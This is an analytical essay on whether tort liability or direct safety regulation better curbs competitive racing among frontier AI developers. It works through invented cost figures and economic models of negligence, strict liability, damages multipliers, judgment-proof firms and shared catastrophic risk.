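# Liability or Direct Regulation: What Slows Unsafe Racing Among AI Developers

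## The problem of racing and the two legal instruments

Companies that develop advanced AI systems compete to release them first. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour takes months, and a company that spends those months may lose customers, data and staff to a faster rival. Competition of this kind is called a racing dynamic when the reward for being first leads developers to spend less time or money on safety, and their rivals to do the same. Two legal instruments could change this. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which injured people enforce mainly by suing under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Direct regulation is a set of requirements that a statute or an agency imposes before any harm occurs. Governments apply both to aviation, driving and food production. People disagree about which is better for AI, partly because nobody is sure which can keep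 up with the technology, and partly because it is unclear how much either slows a race.

### What a delay costs and who gains from it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has finished a system and could spend three more months testing it. The testing would cost the developer $60 million in lost sales. It would also cut the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage to outsiders, people who neither built nor bought the system, from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. That reduces expected harm by $80 million, and a better reputation is worth perhaps $10 million more to the developer. The testing therefore brings $90 million of benefit for $60 million. But if nobody can make the developer pay for accidents, it loses the whole $60 million and gets back only $10 million, so it releases the system at once. The $80 million is an externality, a cost that an actor imposes on others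 and does not bear.

If the developer had no competitors and had to pay for the damage, it would weigh $90 million against $60 million and run the test.

If the developer has a rival with a similar system, similar risks and the same duty to pay, a three-month lead might move $100 million of profit from the slower company to the faster one. Society loses nothing from this transfer, but each company counts the full amount as its own gain or loss. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, when both must pay for all the harm they cause. The amounts are relative to the outcome in which both release at once.

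| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests first | +30 | −70 |
| Developer releases at once | +100 | 0 |

Each developer is $70 million better off releasing at once than testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release at once, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had tested. Full liability would have been enough to prevent this if the lead had been worth less than $30 million. With a lead worth $100 million, the companies would still prefer that they all slow down, but none is willing to do so first.

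Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. The paper, written under an OpenAI affiliation, is an early statement of the idea that AI companies could race to the bottom on safety. They trace the first-mover incentive (the private gain from releasing before rivals) to an early company's ability to patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also concede that the incentive may be weak, because late entrants can copy the front-runner's research and enter a market whose rules are clearer. Some studies they cite find that these benefits often outweigh the advantage of being early, which would make racing less of a concern.

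The example combines three decisions that a law could affect separately. The first is care per release, which is how much a developer spends on making a given system safe, such as on evaluations and safeguards against misuse. The second is when to release the system. More care often delays release because tests take time, but a developer can hire more testers and keep its date, or hold back a finished system without testing it further. The third is the level of activity, which is how many risky systems the developer builds and how widely it deploys them. Running every test on every model may not reduce the total risk if the developer also releases twice as many models.

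### What liability demands

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if they took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the default rule for accidents in the United States, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that it already covers AI developers. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty is usually easy to establish, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The company breaches that duty when it fails to take reasonable care. To decide whether it did, courts look at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, and they treat the violation of a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of breach.

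Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a surgeon who operates carelessly but is not liable because the patient would have died anyway. Where the facts are uncertain, courts traditionally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company developed it. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely avoided causation for this reason. Courts also tend to regard a criminal's misuse of the system as breaking the chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it.

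Finally, harm generally has to be something like physical injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that election interference does not fit easily into either category.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add new activities to this category. Developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, could conceivably qualify.

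Strict liability and negligence can lead a developer to different decisions. In Shavell's basic model, an injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident then happens with probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*. The best level of care, *x\**, minimises the total *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer bears this whole total and so chooses *x\**. Under negligence, the injurer also chooses *x\** if the court sets the standard of reasonable care there, because meeting the standard frees it from paying damages. The rules differ in how they affect the level of activity. Each time it acts, a strictly liable injurer pays *x\* + p(x\*)h* on average, while a careful injurer under negligence pays only *x\**. In the example above, a developer that ran the three-month test would still leave outsiders with a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, or $20 million in expected harm per system. If the system earned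 the developer $15 million after the cost of testing, it would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability.

This model does not treat timing as a separate choice, but one of Shavell's points applies to it. If courts cannot readily observe or evaluate some part of a defendant's conduct, they will leave it out of the standard of reasonable care, and only strict liability will cover it. The release date may well be such a part, because a judge can ask whether a developer ran a particular test but would have more trouble deciding that it should have waited longer to release.

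Product liability is the body of rules on harm from defective products. It is often called strict, but that is true only for manufacturing defects (a single item that came out wrong). For design defects and missing warnings it has moved towards negligence, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, and the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the manufacturer failed to warn adequately. An unsafe AI model would more naturally count as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect, so liability for it would be less strict than the label suggests. It is also not settled whether a model is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the few courts that had considered software had mostly said it was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law US judges often follow, approved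 a project on principles of liability for AI only in October 2024.

Punitive damages are awarded by a court on top of compensation, to punish or deter. The damages multiplier is the total that a defendant pays divided by the harm done, so a multiplier of 1 means exact compensation. Shavell's main justification for going above 1 is that injurers sometimes escape liability. If a liable injurer pays with probability *q*, a multiplier of *1/q* restores the right expected payment, so if only one victim in four can trace the harm and win, the multiplier should be 4. The formula corrects for missing lawsuits but not for a first-mover incentive, because firms in Shavell's model receive no prize for being early. With the figures in the table, even if every victim sued and won, the multiplier would have to be almost 2 for testing to be the more profitable choice. US law does not routinely allow this.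 *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, identifies the tight limits on punitive damages as one of two main gaps in current law, along with the need to prove negligence.

No multiplier helps if the defendant has too little money to pay. A company is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could award. Such a company weighs its precautions against what it can lose rather than the harm it can do, and it also engages in the risky activity too often. If the developer in the example has $200 million in assets and is strictly liable for its $1 billion accident, testing saves it only $16 million in expected damages and $10 million in reputation. Testing costs $60 million, so the developer skips it even without a rival.

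### What direct regulation demands

Shavell defines direct regulation as the state restricting what people may do, for example by requiring factories to install smoke arrestors. For AI, the obvious form is a safety standard, such as a mandatory test for dangerous capabilities before release. Officials can check compliance through audits and incident reports. A licence goes further by requiring the developer to get permission before it trains or deploys a system. Regulators back such rules with fines, which, like damages, the company pays afterwards. But a company can be fined for breaking a rule even if it has hurt nobody, while damages require an injury.

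In the two-company example, a rule that forced both developers to test would leave only the outcome in which each gains $30 million, and neither would have to trust the other. This makes regulation an attractive remedy for races, but it works only if the rule covers every serious competitor and requires an effective test. Askell and colleagues doubt that either condition would be met, because AI companies can move abroad fairly easily and regulators may not be able to tell how risky a system is.

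Safety regulations also affect liability cases. Breaking a safety rule helps a plaintiff prove negligence, while obeying it is normally evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. A legislature can go further by enacting a compliance defence, or safe harbour, which protects a defendant from some or all liability if it met a stated standard.

### Why drug makers do not all race to the bottom

Being first to market is valuable in many industries, so Askell and colleagues ask why races to the bottom on safety are not everywhere. Their example is pharmaceuticals, where a company could reach patients sooner by cutting its trials short. They think the most plausible explanation is that established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally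 accept, and companies still compete on speed above that floor. Liability lowers the expected profit from skimping on safety, and regulation either removes the option or penalizes it. Buyers add pressure by paying less for products they know to be unsafe.

They argue that each of these forces is weaker in AI. Buyers, and often developers, cannot judge the safety of a complex model. Much of the harm may fall on people who did not buy the product, and it may be too diffuse to attribute to any one company. Little regulation was aimed at AI when they wrote in 2019.

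Their explanation is reasonable, but they do not test it, and they allow in a footnote for another one, that a long lead may not be the best strategy in a technological race. The word "jointly" raises a further difficulty. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews a new drug before sale, and its maker faces product liability suits afterwards. A separate article in Lawfare recommends the same combination for AI. Because drug makers face both at once, we cannot tell from their good behaviour which instrument produces it, or whether either would do so alone. Self-regulation raises the same difficulty. Askell and colleagues contrast the nuclear industry's inspection body, which many observers rate a success, with the chemical industry's weaker Responsible Care programme, and suggest that the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator with real sanctions stands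 behind it. To separate the effects of the two instruments, we need cases in which one changed and the other did not.

### Two claims about liability

Supporters of liability make one claim about speed and another about races.

One argument for liability is that it adapts to new technology sooner than statutes do. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that because courts judge each case on its own facts after harm has occurred, no regulator has to rewrite the rules each time the technology changes. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tort law as governing new technologies automatically, before anyone passes a statute about them, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it America's current default for frontier AI. It is hard to dispute that tort law already applies, but courts may be slow to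 tell developers what reasonable care requires. Years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, and most viable claims settle before a court decides anything. Askell and colleagues feared that both liability and regulation could be too slow if AI progress were rapid.

The other claim is that liability reduces competitive underinvestment in safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one careless company can weaken every other company's incentive to be careful. The prospect of damages should counter this by making carelessness expensive for all of them. How well it works depends on how much a lead is worth, how often victims can prove their case, and whether the company can pay. Testing the claim requires evidence from competitors who face both possible damages and pressure to be first, not just evidence that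 liability makes a lone company more careful.

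## Economic theory: when liability works better than regulation

Economists first compared liability and regulation for a firm with no rivals. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that decide which is better: whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm it does, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI developers, the first and last factors mostly favour liability, and the other two favour regulation.

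Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could run a $40 million test before releasing a system. The test would cut the chance of a $2 billion harm to outsiders from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, lowering expected harm by $60 million. Society would therefore gain $20 million if the developer ran it. If the developer is strictly liable, certain to lose in court and rich enough to pay, it saves the whole $60 million in expected damages, so it will run the test without being ordered to.

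### Who knows the risk

Under strict liability, only the developer needs to know what the test costs and how much harm it prevents. A regulator who wants to order the test needs to know both for every firm the order covers.

Suppose a second developer has a less dangerous system, and the same $40 million test would cut its risk by only one percentage point. The test would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a uniform mandate would waste $20 million on this developer. If the industry had equal numbers of each kind of developer, this waste would cancel the gain from testing the more dangerous systems, and the mandate would have no net benefit. Full liability would do better because only the first kind of developer would test.

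Shavell thinks this explains why we leave ordinary accidents to tort law. No authority could know how likely a particular tree is to fall on a neighbour's garage. But everyone knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and it is fairly easy to find out how to pasteurise milk, so rules work well enough for those risks. He adds that for many health and environmental risks, the government's experts may understand the danger better than the firm does.

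AI developers probably know more than regulators about some risks of their systems, but may know less about others. A developer knows how it trained its model, what its internal tests found and what more testing would cost, while Askell and colleagues doubted that regulators could judge the risk of a system at all. This favours liability. But how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon depends partly on which steps are hard for that person, and government scientists may know more about this than the developer and be unwilling to publish it. There may also be risks that neither side understands, where the developer has no advantage in knowledge.

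The developer's better knowledge is a strong argument for strict liability but a weaker one for negligence, the usual rule in the United States. Under negligence, a court has to decide whether the developer should have run the test, so it needs much of the information that the regulator lacked. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators do not realise that the shield is worth its cost, a court may not realise it either.

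### Whether the developer will have to pay

Suppose there is only a one-in-two chance that a court will hold the first developer liable for the harm it causes. Testing now saves it $30 million in expected damages rather than $60 million, so it skips the $40 million test. It also skips the test if it is certain to be liable but has only $500 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so cutting the chance of an accident by three percentage points saves it only $15 million. If both problems apply, testing saves it $7.5 million.

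If the developer has enough assets to cover the full damages, the test is worthwhile to it only if its chance of being held liable is at least two in three. If it is certain to be held liable, it needs at least $1.33 billion in assets. Doubling damages would make up for a one-in-two chance of escaping liability, but not for a lack of assets. A mandate works in all these cases if the regulator can stop the developer from releasing an untested system, because the mandate does not depend on what the developer might pay later.

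Shavell gives several reasons why those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. The harm may be hard to trace to its source, appear only after many years, or be spread so thinly that no single victim gains from suing. He also points out that even a large firm can do more damage than it can pay for, as with a nuclear accident or widespread exposure to asbestos.

With AI, these problems tend to arise for different harms. If a model helped criminals commit thousands of small frauds, its developer could probably pay each victim, but few victims could show which model was involved. If a model helped someone shut down a national power grid, investigators would have strong reason to identify it, but its developer might be unable to pay. Large technology companies could absorb the $2 billion loss in the example, though many start-ups could not, and no company could pay for the worst accidents that people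 fear from AI.

### What each system costs to run

Regulators check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts examine a firm's care only after it has hurt someone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, bases the case for negligence on this difference. In the extreme case, where proper care removes the risk completely, firms would take that care and nobody would sue, so liability would cost nothing to enforce, but a regulator would still have to pay inspectors.

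In the example, suppose auditing the test before each release costs $3 million, and a lawsuit costs the two sides a combined $100 million. Only one tested release in fifty leads to an accident, so lawsuits cost an average of $2 million per release, which is less than the audit.

This comparison depends heavily on the cost of a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell report that in product liability cases, legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, a $2 billion award would involve over $2 billion in legal expenses. That is more than $40 million per release on average, or as much as the test itself. The rate is probably too high for one enormous claim, since much legal work does not grow with the sum at stake, but it could be about right for thousands of small claims. Only a few developers build the most capable systems, which also keeps down the cost of auditing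 them. I expect running costs to matter less than the other three considerations when the possible harm is in the billions.

Together, the four considerations favour liability most clearly when a wealthy developer does moderate harm that victims can trace to it. They favour regulation when the harm is too diffuse to sue over or too large for the developer to pay for.

### Why it may be best to use both

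In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell also asked what happens when the same firms face both liability and regulation. He assumes that firms differ in the harm *h* an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only the distribution of *h* across firms. Every firm has assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q* if it causes harm. As before, a firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p(x)*.

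Under liability alone, a firm chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*.

The firm therefore behaves as if an accident would cause harm of only *q · min{h, y}*. If *q* is below 1 or the firm cannot pay for all the harm, it takes too little care. But more dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, until the harm they could cause exceeds their assets.

Under regulation alone, the regulator has to choose one standard *s* for everybody, and the best it can do is minimise

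*s + p(s) · E(h)*,

where *E(h)* is the average harm. This standard is right for the average firm. Safer firms have to spend too much, and more dangerous ones are allowed to spend too little.

When a firm faces both liability and a regulatory standard, it takes the care that the standard requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. If it relaxes the standard slightly, the safer firms spend less on care, which is mostly good because they were spending too much. The most dangerous firms don't cut their spending, because fear of damages already makes them spend more than the standard requires.

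Shavell works through a case in which *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)* and *h* is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care per firm. The table shows how the answer changes with firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets of each firm | Chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if only one is used | Best standard if both are used |
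|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first row, the standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and liability makes all the others spend more than $70. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. This matters for AI because people sometimes defend liability as a useful supplement to regulation while accepting that victims will rarely win or collect. In Shavell's model, liability is a useful supplement only if it makes some firms do more than the regulator requires. If every firm is sure to be sued and able to pay, the best standard is zero.

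He then supposes that the harm also depends on a factor that the regulator knows about and the firms do not, perhaps because it is too technical to communicate easily. If firms underestimate this part of the risk, they take too little care even when they expect to pay full damages, which strengthens the case for a standard. If they overestimate it, liability alone may already lead them to take more care than is best for society. A regulator that has evidence of a model's danger that the developer lacks should therefore set a higher standard than one that only shares the developer's estimate.

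Uncertainty about what courts require is another reason to use both liability and regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, consider firms that face negligence liability but do not know where a court will set the standard of care. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a court would find it negligent for skipping the $40 million test. Without the test, expected harm is $100 million. Leaving aside disputes over causation, the developer expects to pay $30 million in damages if it skips the test, which is less than the test costs, so it does not run the test.

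Uncertainty can also lead firms to take too much care. Suppose the developer runs the test, which leaves $40 million of expected harm, but still expects a 50% chance that a court would find it careless. It could spend $10 million on paperwork that prevents no accidents but reduces this chance to 10%. The developer would spend the money, because its expected damages would fall by $16 million, from $20 million to $4 million. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulation can correct the inefficiency when firms take too little care, and that the regulatory standard should then be lower than it would be without liability. This analysis is particularly relevant to AI, where few court decisions have established what reasonable care means for developers.

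Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that combining liability and regulation can also be best when injurers differ in wealth. Suppose a basic check costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the $2 billion harm from 6 per cent to 5 per cent at every developer. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so every developer should run it. A developer with $5 billion in assets will do so if it is fully liable. A developer with $500 million will not, because it can't pay more than its assets and the check therefore reduces its expected liability by only $5 million. If the regulator requires the basic check and leaves the $40 million test to liability, the poorer developers run the check, and the richer ones add the test if their systems are dangerous enough to justify it. A poor developer with a dangerous system still skips the test, even though it should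 run it.

These models support a modest minimum standard with liability on top. Shavell observes that many risky activities already face both regulation and liability, that people regard the regulations as a minimum, and that complying with them does not normally prevent a lawsuit. If compliance did prevent lawsuits, a firm that met the minimum would have no legal reason to do more, and the case for a low standard would fail. A law that made compliance a complete defence would therefore need a higher standard.

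### What the models assume

Shavell proves that liability alone, regulation alone or both together could be best, depending on how likely lawsuits are, how rich firms are and how much firms differ. Nobody has measured these things for AI well enough to put numbers into his formulas, so the models are more useful for working out what to look for than for choosing a law.

They also assume that the regulator chooses the best standard for society that it can with limited information, and that courts award damages exactly equal to the harm done. Shavell admits that interest groups influence what regulators do in practice. An AI company that helps write its own safety standard might get one that suits it better than the public.

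These models also do not account for standards going out of date or courts taking ten years to decide a case, so we cannot use them to judge whether liability adapts to new technology faster than statutes do.

The most important assumption for racing is that every dollar a firm spends on care is also a dollar of cost to society. That is reasonable for a smoke alarm, but it leaves out the sales a developer loses to a rival during a delay, which are a cost to the developer but not to society. Those lost sales could lead a developer to skip the $40 million test even under full liability.

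### Whether liability adds anything

In the models, only liability punishes a careless firm when there is no regulation. In practice, customers may punish it too. Polinsky and Shavell argue that customers and regulators together often give firms enough reason to be careful, and that product liability may not be worth having for many widely sold products. They define product liability as a manufacturer's liability to its own customers.

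Polinsky and Shavell give several examples of how strongly customers can react. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 per cent to 5 per cent in 1982, after seven people died from taking contaminated capsules. Audi's sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Popular products also attract journalists and regulators, who look for problems that could affect many people. Polinsky and Shavell say that studies of widely sold products have found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability.

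They accept that liability has other benefits, but think these are smaller than they look. It compensates victims, but many already have insurance. It also raises the price of dangerous products, which signals the danger to buyers who underestimate it, but legal costs can push the price up too far. They weigh these benefits against the high cost of litigation and conclude that the case for product liability is weak where customers and regulators are both effective, and stronger for products that sell in small numbers.

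Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few stories about falling sales and some inconclusive studies do not show that liability is useless, and are very little evidence for abandoning a whole body of law. They doubt that any body of law could pass such a test, and they think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. They also point out that the argument applies to ordinary negligence as well as strict liability, and would leave injured customers with fewer claims than they had under an 1842 English rule that let only direct buyers sue a careless seller. They argue that someone wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

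Polinsky and Shavell said that their article was not an immediate call to change the law. In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, they again limit their claim to many products, especially widely sold ones.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that a handful of studies finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. But we can't tell from their point about accountability whether liability makes firms more careful, which is what matters for racing. As Polinsky and Shavell say, for that we need to know what liability adds to the pressure firms already face.

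How much pressure customers exert depends on what they know. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey of the economics, writes the full price of a product as

*P = p + s + r(s)L*,

where *p* is the basic cost of making it, *s* is spending on safety, *r(s)* is the chance of an injury and *L* is the loss. If buyers know all of this, they choose the product with the lowest full price, and sellers have to provide the right amount of safety whether or not they are liable. But buyers learn slowly about rare accidents. If a defect doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, hardly any of them will notice from using the product. Even well-informed buyers may care too little about safety if their insurer pays for the injury and does not charge them more for choosing a dangerous product.

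Some AI products are widely used and journalists watch them closely, so Polinsky and Shavell's argument may apply to harms that users suffer and can recognise. It applies much less to the accidents that worry people most, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the developer. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say the case for liability is stronger when firms injure strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or people living near a chemical plant that explodes, because strangers cannot punish the firm by buying from someone else.

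This difference also changes how competition affects safety. Geistfeld explains that when buyers are informed, even a monopolist has no reason to sell an unsafe product. If it spends a dollar less on safety than the best level, buyers expect more than a dollar in extra accident costs, so it does better by keeping the product safe and charging a high price. When the danger is to strangers, buyers don't have this reason to object. A developer that skips the $40 million test can offer buyers a lower price or an earlier release, and a more careful rival may lose their business.

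## Models of races with liability or safety standards

A developer that loses business to a faster rival has a reason to cut its own testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of this idea. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and more safety makes it slower. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster.

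In the model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely. Hostility between teams can too, because each team then minds more if another wins. Both effects are stronger when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill, which suggests that secrecy can reduce it.

This model includes no law, so nobody can sue the winner or stop it from releasing its system. Each team chooses its level of safety only once. Later models add legal penalties, and some let firms change speed in response to a rival.

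### Adding a rival to the example

In the earlier example, a $40 million test cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. A fully liable developer without rivals runs the test, because it saves $60 million in expected damages. If a competitor has a similar system, delaying release to run the test would also lose the developer $150 million in expected winnings, because some customers would go to the competitor and stay there. Testing then costs $190 million and saves $60 million, so the developer releases the system without testing.

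Damages equal to the harm don't make testing worthwhile for the developer here, even though victims always win in court and the developer can always pay. Testing becomes worthwhile only if damages are about 3.2 times the harm, or about 6.3 times if victims win only half the time. At 3.2 times the harm, an accident would cost the developer over $6 billion. If the developer has only $5 billion in assets, it can't lose that much, so it would still skip the test.

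Negligence works somewhat better on the same figures. Suppose courts treat skipping the test as negligent and make a negligent developer pay for any accident that follows. A developer that tests avoids all of its $100 million in expected damages, so a multiplier of 1.9 is enough. But this works only if courts are certain to require the test. They must also hold a developer that skips it liable for accidents the test would not have prevented, contrary to the ordinary rule on causation.

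If a regulator makes both companies run the test, neither falls behind the other, so neither loses the $150 million. Each pays $40 million for the test and, if it is also fully liable, saves $60 million in expected damages. Both are then $20 million better off than if both had released at once, so they have a reason to support the rule.

The companies also have a reason to break the mandate. A company that secretly skipped the test while its rival complied would save $40 million, win $150 million and expect to pay $60 million more in damages, for a net gain of $130 million. If the regulator catches half of violators, the fine must be at least $260 million to cancel that gain. Without liability, the gain would be $190 million and the fine would have to be at least $380 million, so liability makes the mandate easier to enforce. No fine would stop a third company outside the regulator's reach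 from releasing first and taking business from both others.

### The best multiplier for a race

Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, ask what damages should be when firms race to bring a new product to market and going faster makes accidents more likely. The best multiplier is

*1 + (n − 1)V / (e · x · d)*.

Here *n* is the number of firms and *V* is what each expects to gain from the race. The probability of an accident is *x* and the harm it does is *d*, so expected harm is *x · d*. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly speed affects the probability of an accident. If *e* is 2, going 1 per cent faster makes an accident 2 per cent more likely.

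A simple contest leads to the same formula. Suppose three firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined speed. The winner makes $300 million, so *V* is $100 million. Expected harm from the winner's product is $50 million, and *e* is 2.

If one firm goes 1 per cent faster, its chance of winning rises from 33.33 to 33.56 per cent, which is worth about $0.67 million. That amount comes entirely out of its rivals' expected winnings, so society gains nothing.

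The extra speed also makes the firm's product more dangerous, raising expected harm if the firm wins from $50 million to $51 million. The firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the extra speed adds about $0.33 million of expected harm.

Going faster also gets the product to people sooner. At the best speed for society, the value of getting it slightly sooner equals the extra expected harm. Suppose the winner can charge customers for that value. With exact compensation, the firm then gains $0.33 million from delivering sooner and pays $0.33 million in extra damages. These cancel, but the firm still gains the $0.67 million from its rivals, so it goes faster than is best for society.

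To stop it, the law has to charge the firm another $0.67 million, which is twice the extra harm. The multiplier should therefore be 3, so that the firm pays for the extra harm once as compensation and twice more to remove what it gains from its rivals.

For a single firm the formula gives a multiplier of 1, because the firm has no rivals to take winnings from. Shavell's case for exact compensation is therefore right for such a firm. If the prize stays at $300 million, the multiplier is 2.5 with two firms, 3 with three and 3.7 with ten. It never reaches 4, because each firm's expected share of the prize shrinks as more firms join.

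The size of the prize matters much more. If each of the three firms expected to gain $10 billion, the multiplier would be 201. If the $50 million of expected harm came from a 2.5 per cent chance of a $2 billion accident, a court would have to award $402 billion, which few if any companies could pay. Liability therefore fails when the prize is very large, even if a court can measure the harm perfectly.

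The formula also produces larger awards when accidents are rarer. In the original example, the extra damages must cost the winner an average of $100 million, regardless of how likely an accident is. If the chance of the $2 billion accident falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the multiplier rises from 3 to 21 and the award from $6 billion to $42 billion. The extra damages are in effect a tax on speed that the winner pays only after an accident. A government could collect the tax more easily by charging it at release instead.

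Besides changing the release date, a multiplier of 3 makes firms spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of harm through precautions that take no time, and it may lead them to abandon products worth having. A rule about timing avoids both problems. In the United States, constitutional limits on punitive damages could also stop courts from using the formula.

### When a developer should launch

Many products become safer gradually, and the firm has to decide when they are safe enough. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) studies this decision for goods such as self-driving cars. Strict liability and negligence can lead the firm to different decisions, as some invented numbers show.

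Suppose a system would cause $100 million in expected harm if its developer launched it today. One month of further work would reduce this to $65 million, two months to $40 million and three months to $25 million. Each month of delay costs $20 million in lost sales. A strictly liable developer waits two months, because the third month would cost $20 million and save only $15 million.

Suppose that under a negligence rule, courts check only whether the developer ran its industry's customary tests, which take one month. If the developer runs them and then launches, it owes nothing for later accidents, so it has no reason to spend a second month reducing expected harm by another $25 million. Courts could correct this by requiring two months of work, if they were able to judge release dates.

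Suppose each month of delay also forfeits $30 million to a competitor, bringing the total cost of a month to $50 million. The strictly liable developer now launches at once, because even the first month saves it only $35 million. Under negligence it still waits one month, because missing the standard would expose it to the full $100 million. Strict liability would need a multiplier of 2 to bring back the two-month delay. So negligence gives developers in a race more reason than strict liability does to keep taking precautions that courts already recognise, at least if the threat of full damages is credible, but it gives them no reason to take precautions that courts don't recognise.

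A longer delay isn't always safer. If self-driving cars would crash less often than human drivers, each month of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Strict liability could make a manufacturer launch too late, because it has to pay the pedestrians its cars hit but receives nothing from those whom human drivers would have hit.

### A catastrophe that ruins everyone

Several models from 2026, all preprints, deal with harm so large that it would also destroy the firm that caused it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a developer in a race might not be careful about such harm, even though the harm would destroy the developer too.

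Two rivals are each able to deploy a system at cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and whoever deployed it wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

- going first: *πV − (1 − π)D − I*
- going second: *−(1 − π)D*.

Each rival compares its payoff from going first with its payoff from not going first. The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

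Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $1 trillion. Each side does better by deploying first than second if the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. But the side that deploys first expects a loss unless the prize exceeds $262.5 billion, and the two sides together expect a loss unless it exceeds $512.5 billion. For any prize between $12.5 billion and $262.5 billion, each side therefore rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If a catastrophe cost each side twice as much, the range would extend up to $512.5 billion, but each side would still rush to deploy once the prize exceeded $12.5 billion.

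Private liability works because only the side that deployed pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. A developer that would owe *P* after a catastrophe deploys first only when *πV* exceeds *I + (1 − π)P*. A liability of $100 billion raises the point at which it deploys from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. Reaching the point that is best for both sides requires a *P* of *2D*, or $2 trillion, because the deployer must count its rival's loss as well as its own.

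Tan accepts that nobody could pay such a sum and that nobody would be left to collect it after an existential catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes a remedy closer to regulation than to tort. Developers would post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The formula doesn't quite match this proposal, because under the formula the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified deployer always lost its collateral, $400 billion would have the same effect in the example as a $2 trillion liability, but that is still too much for almost anyone.

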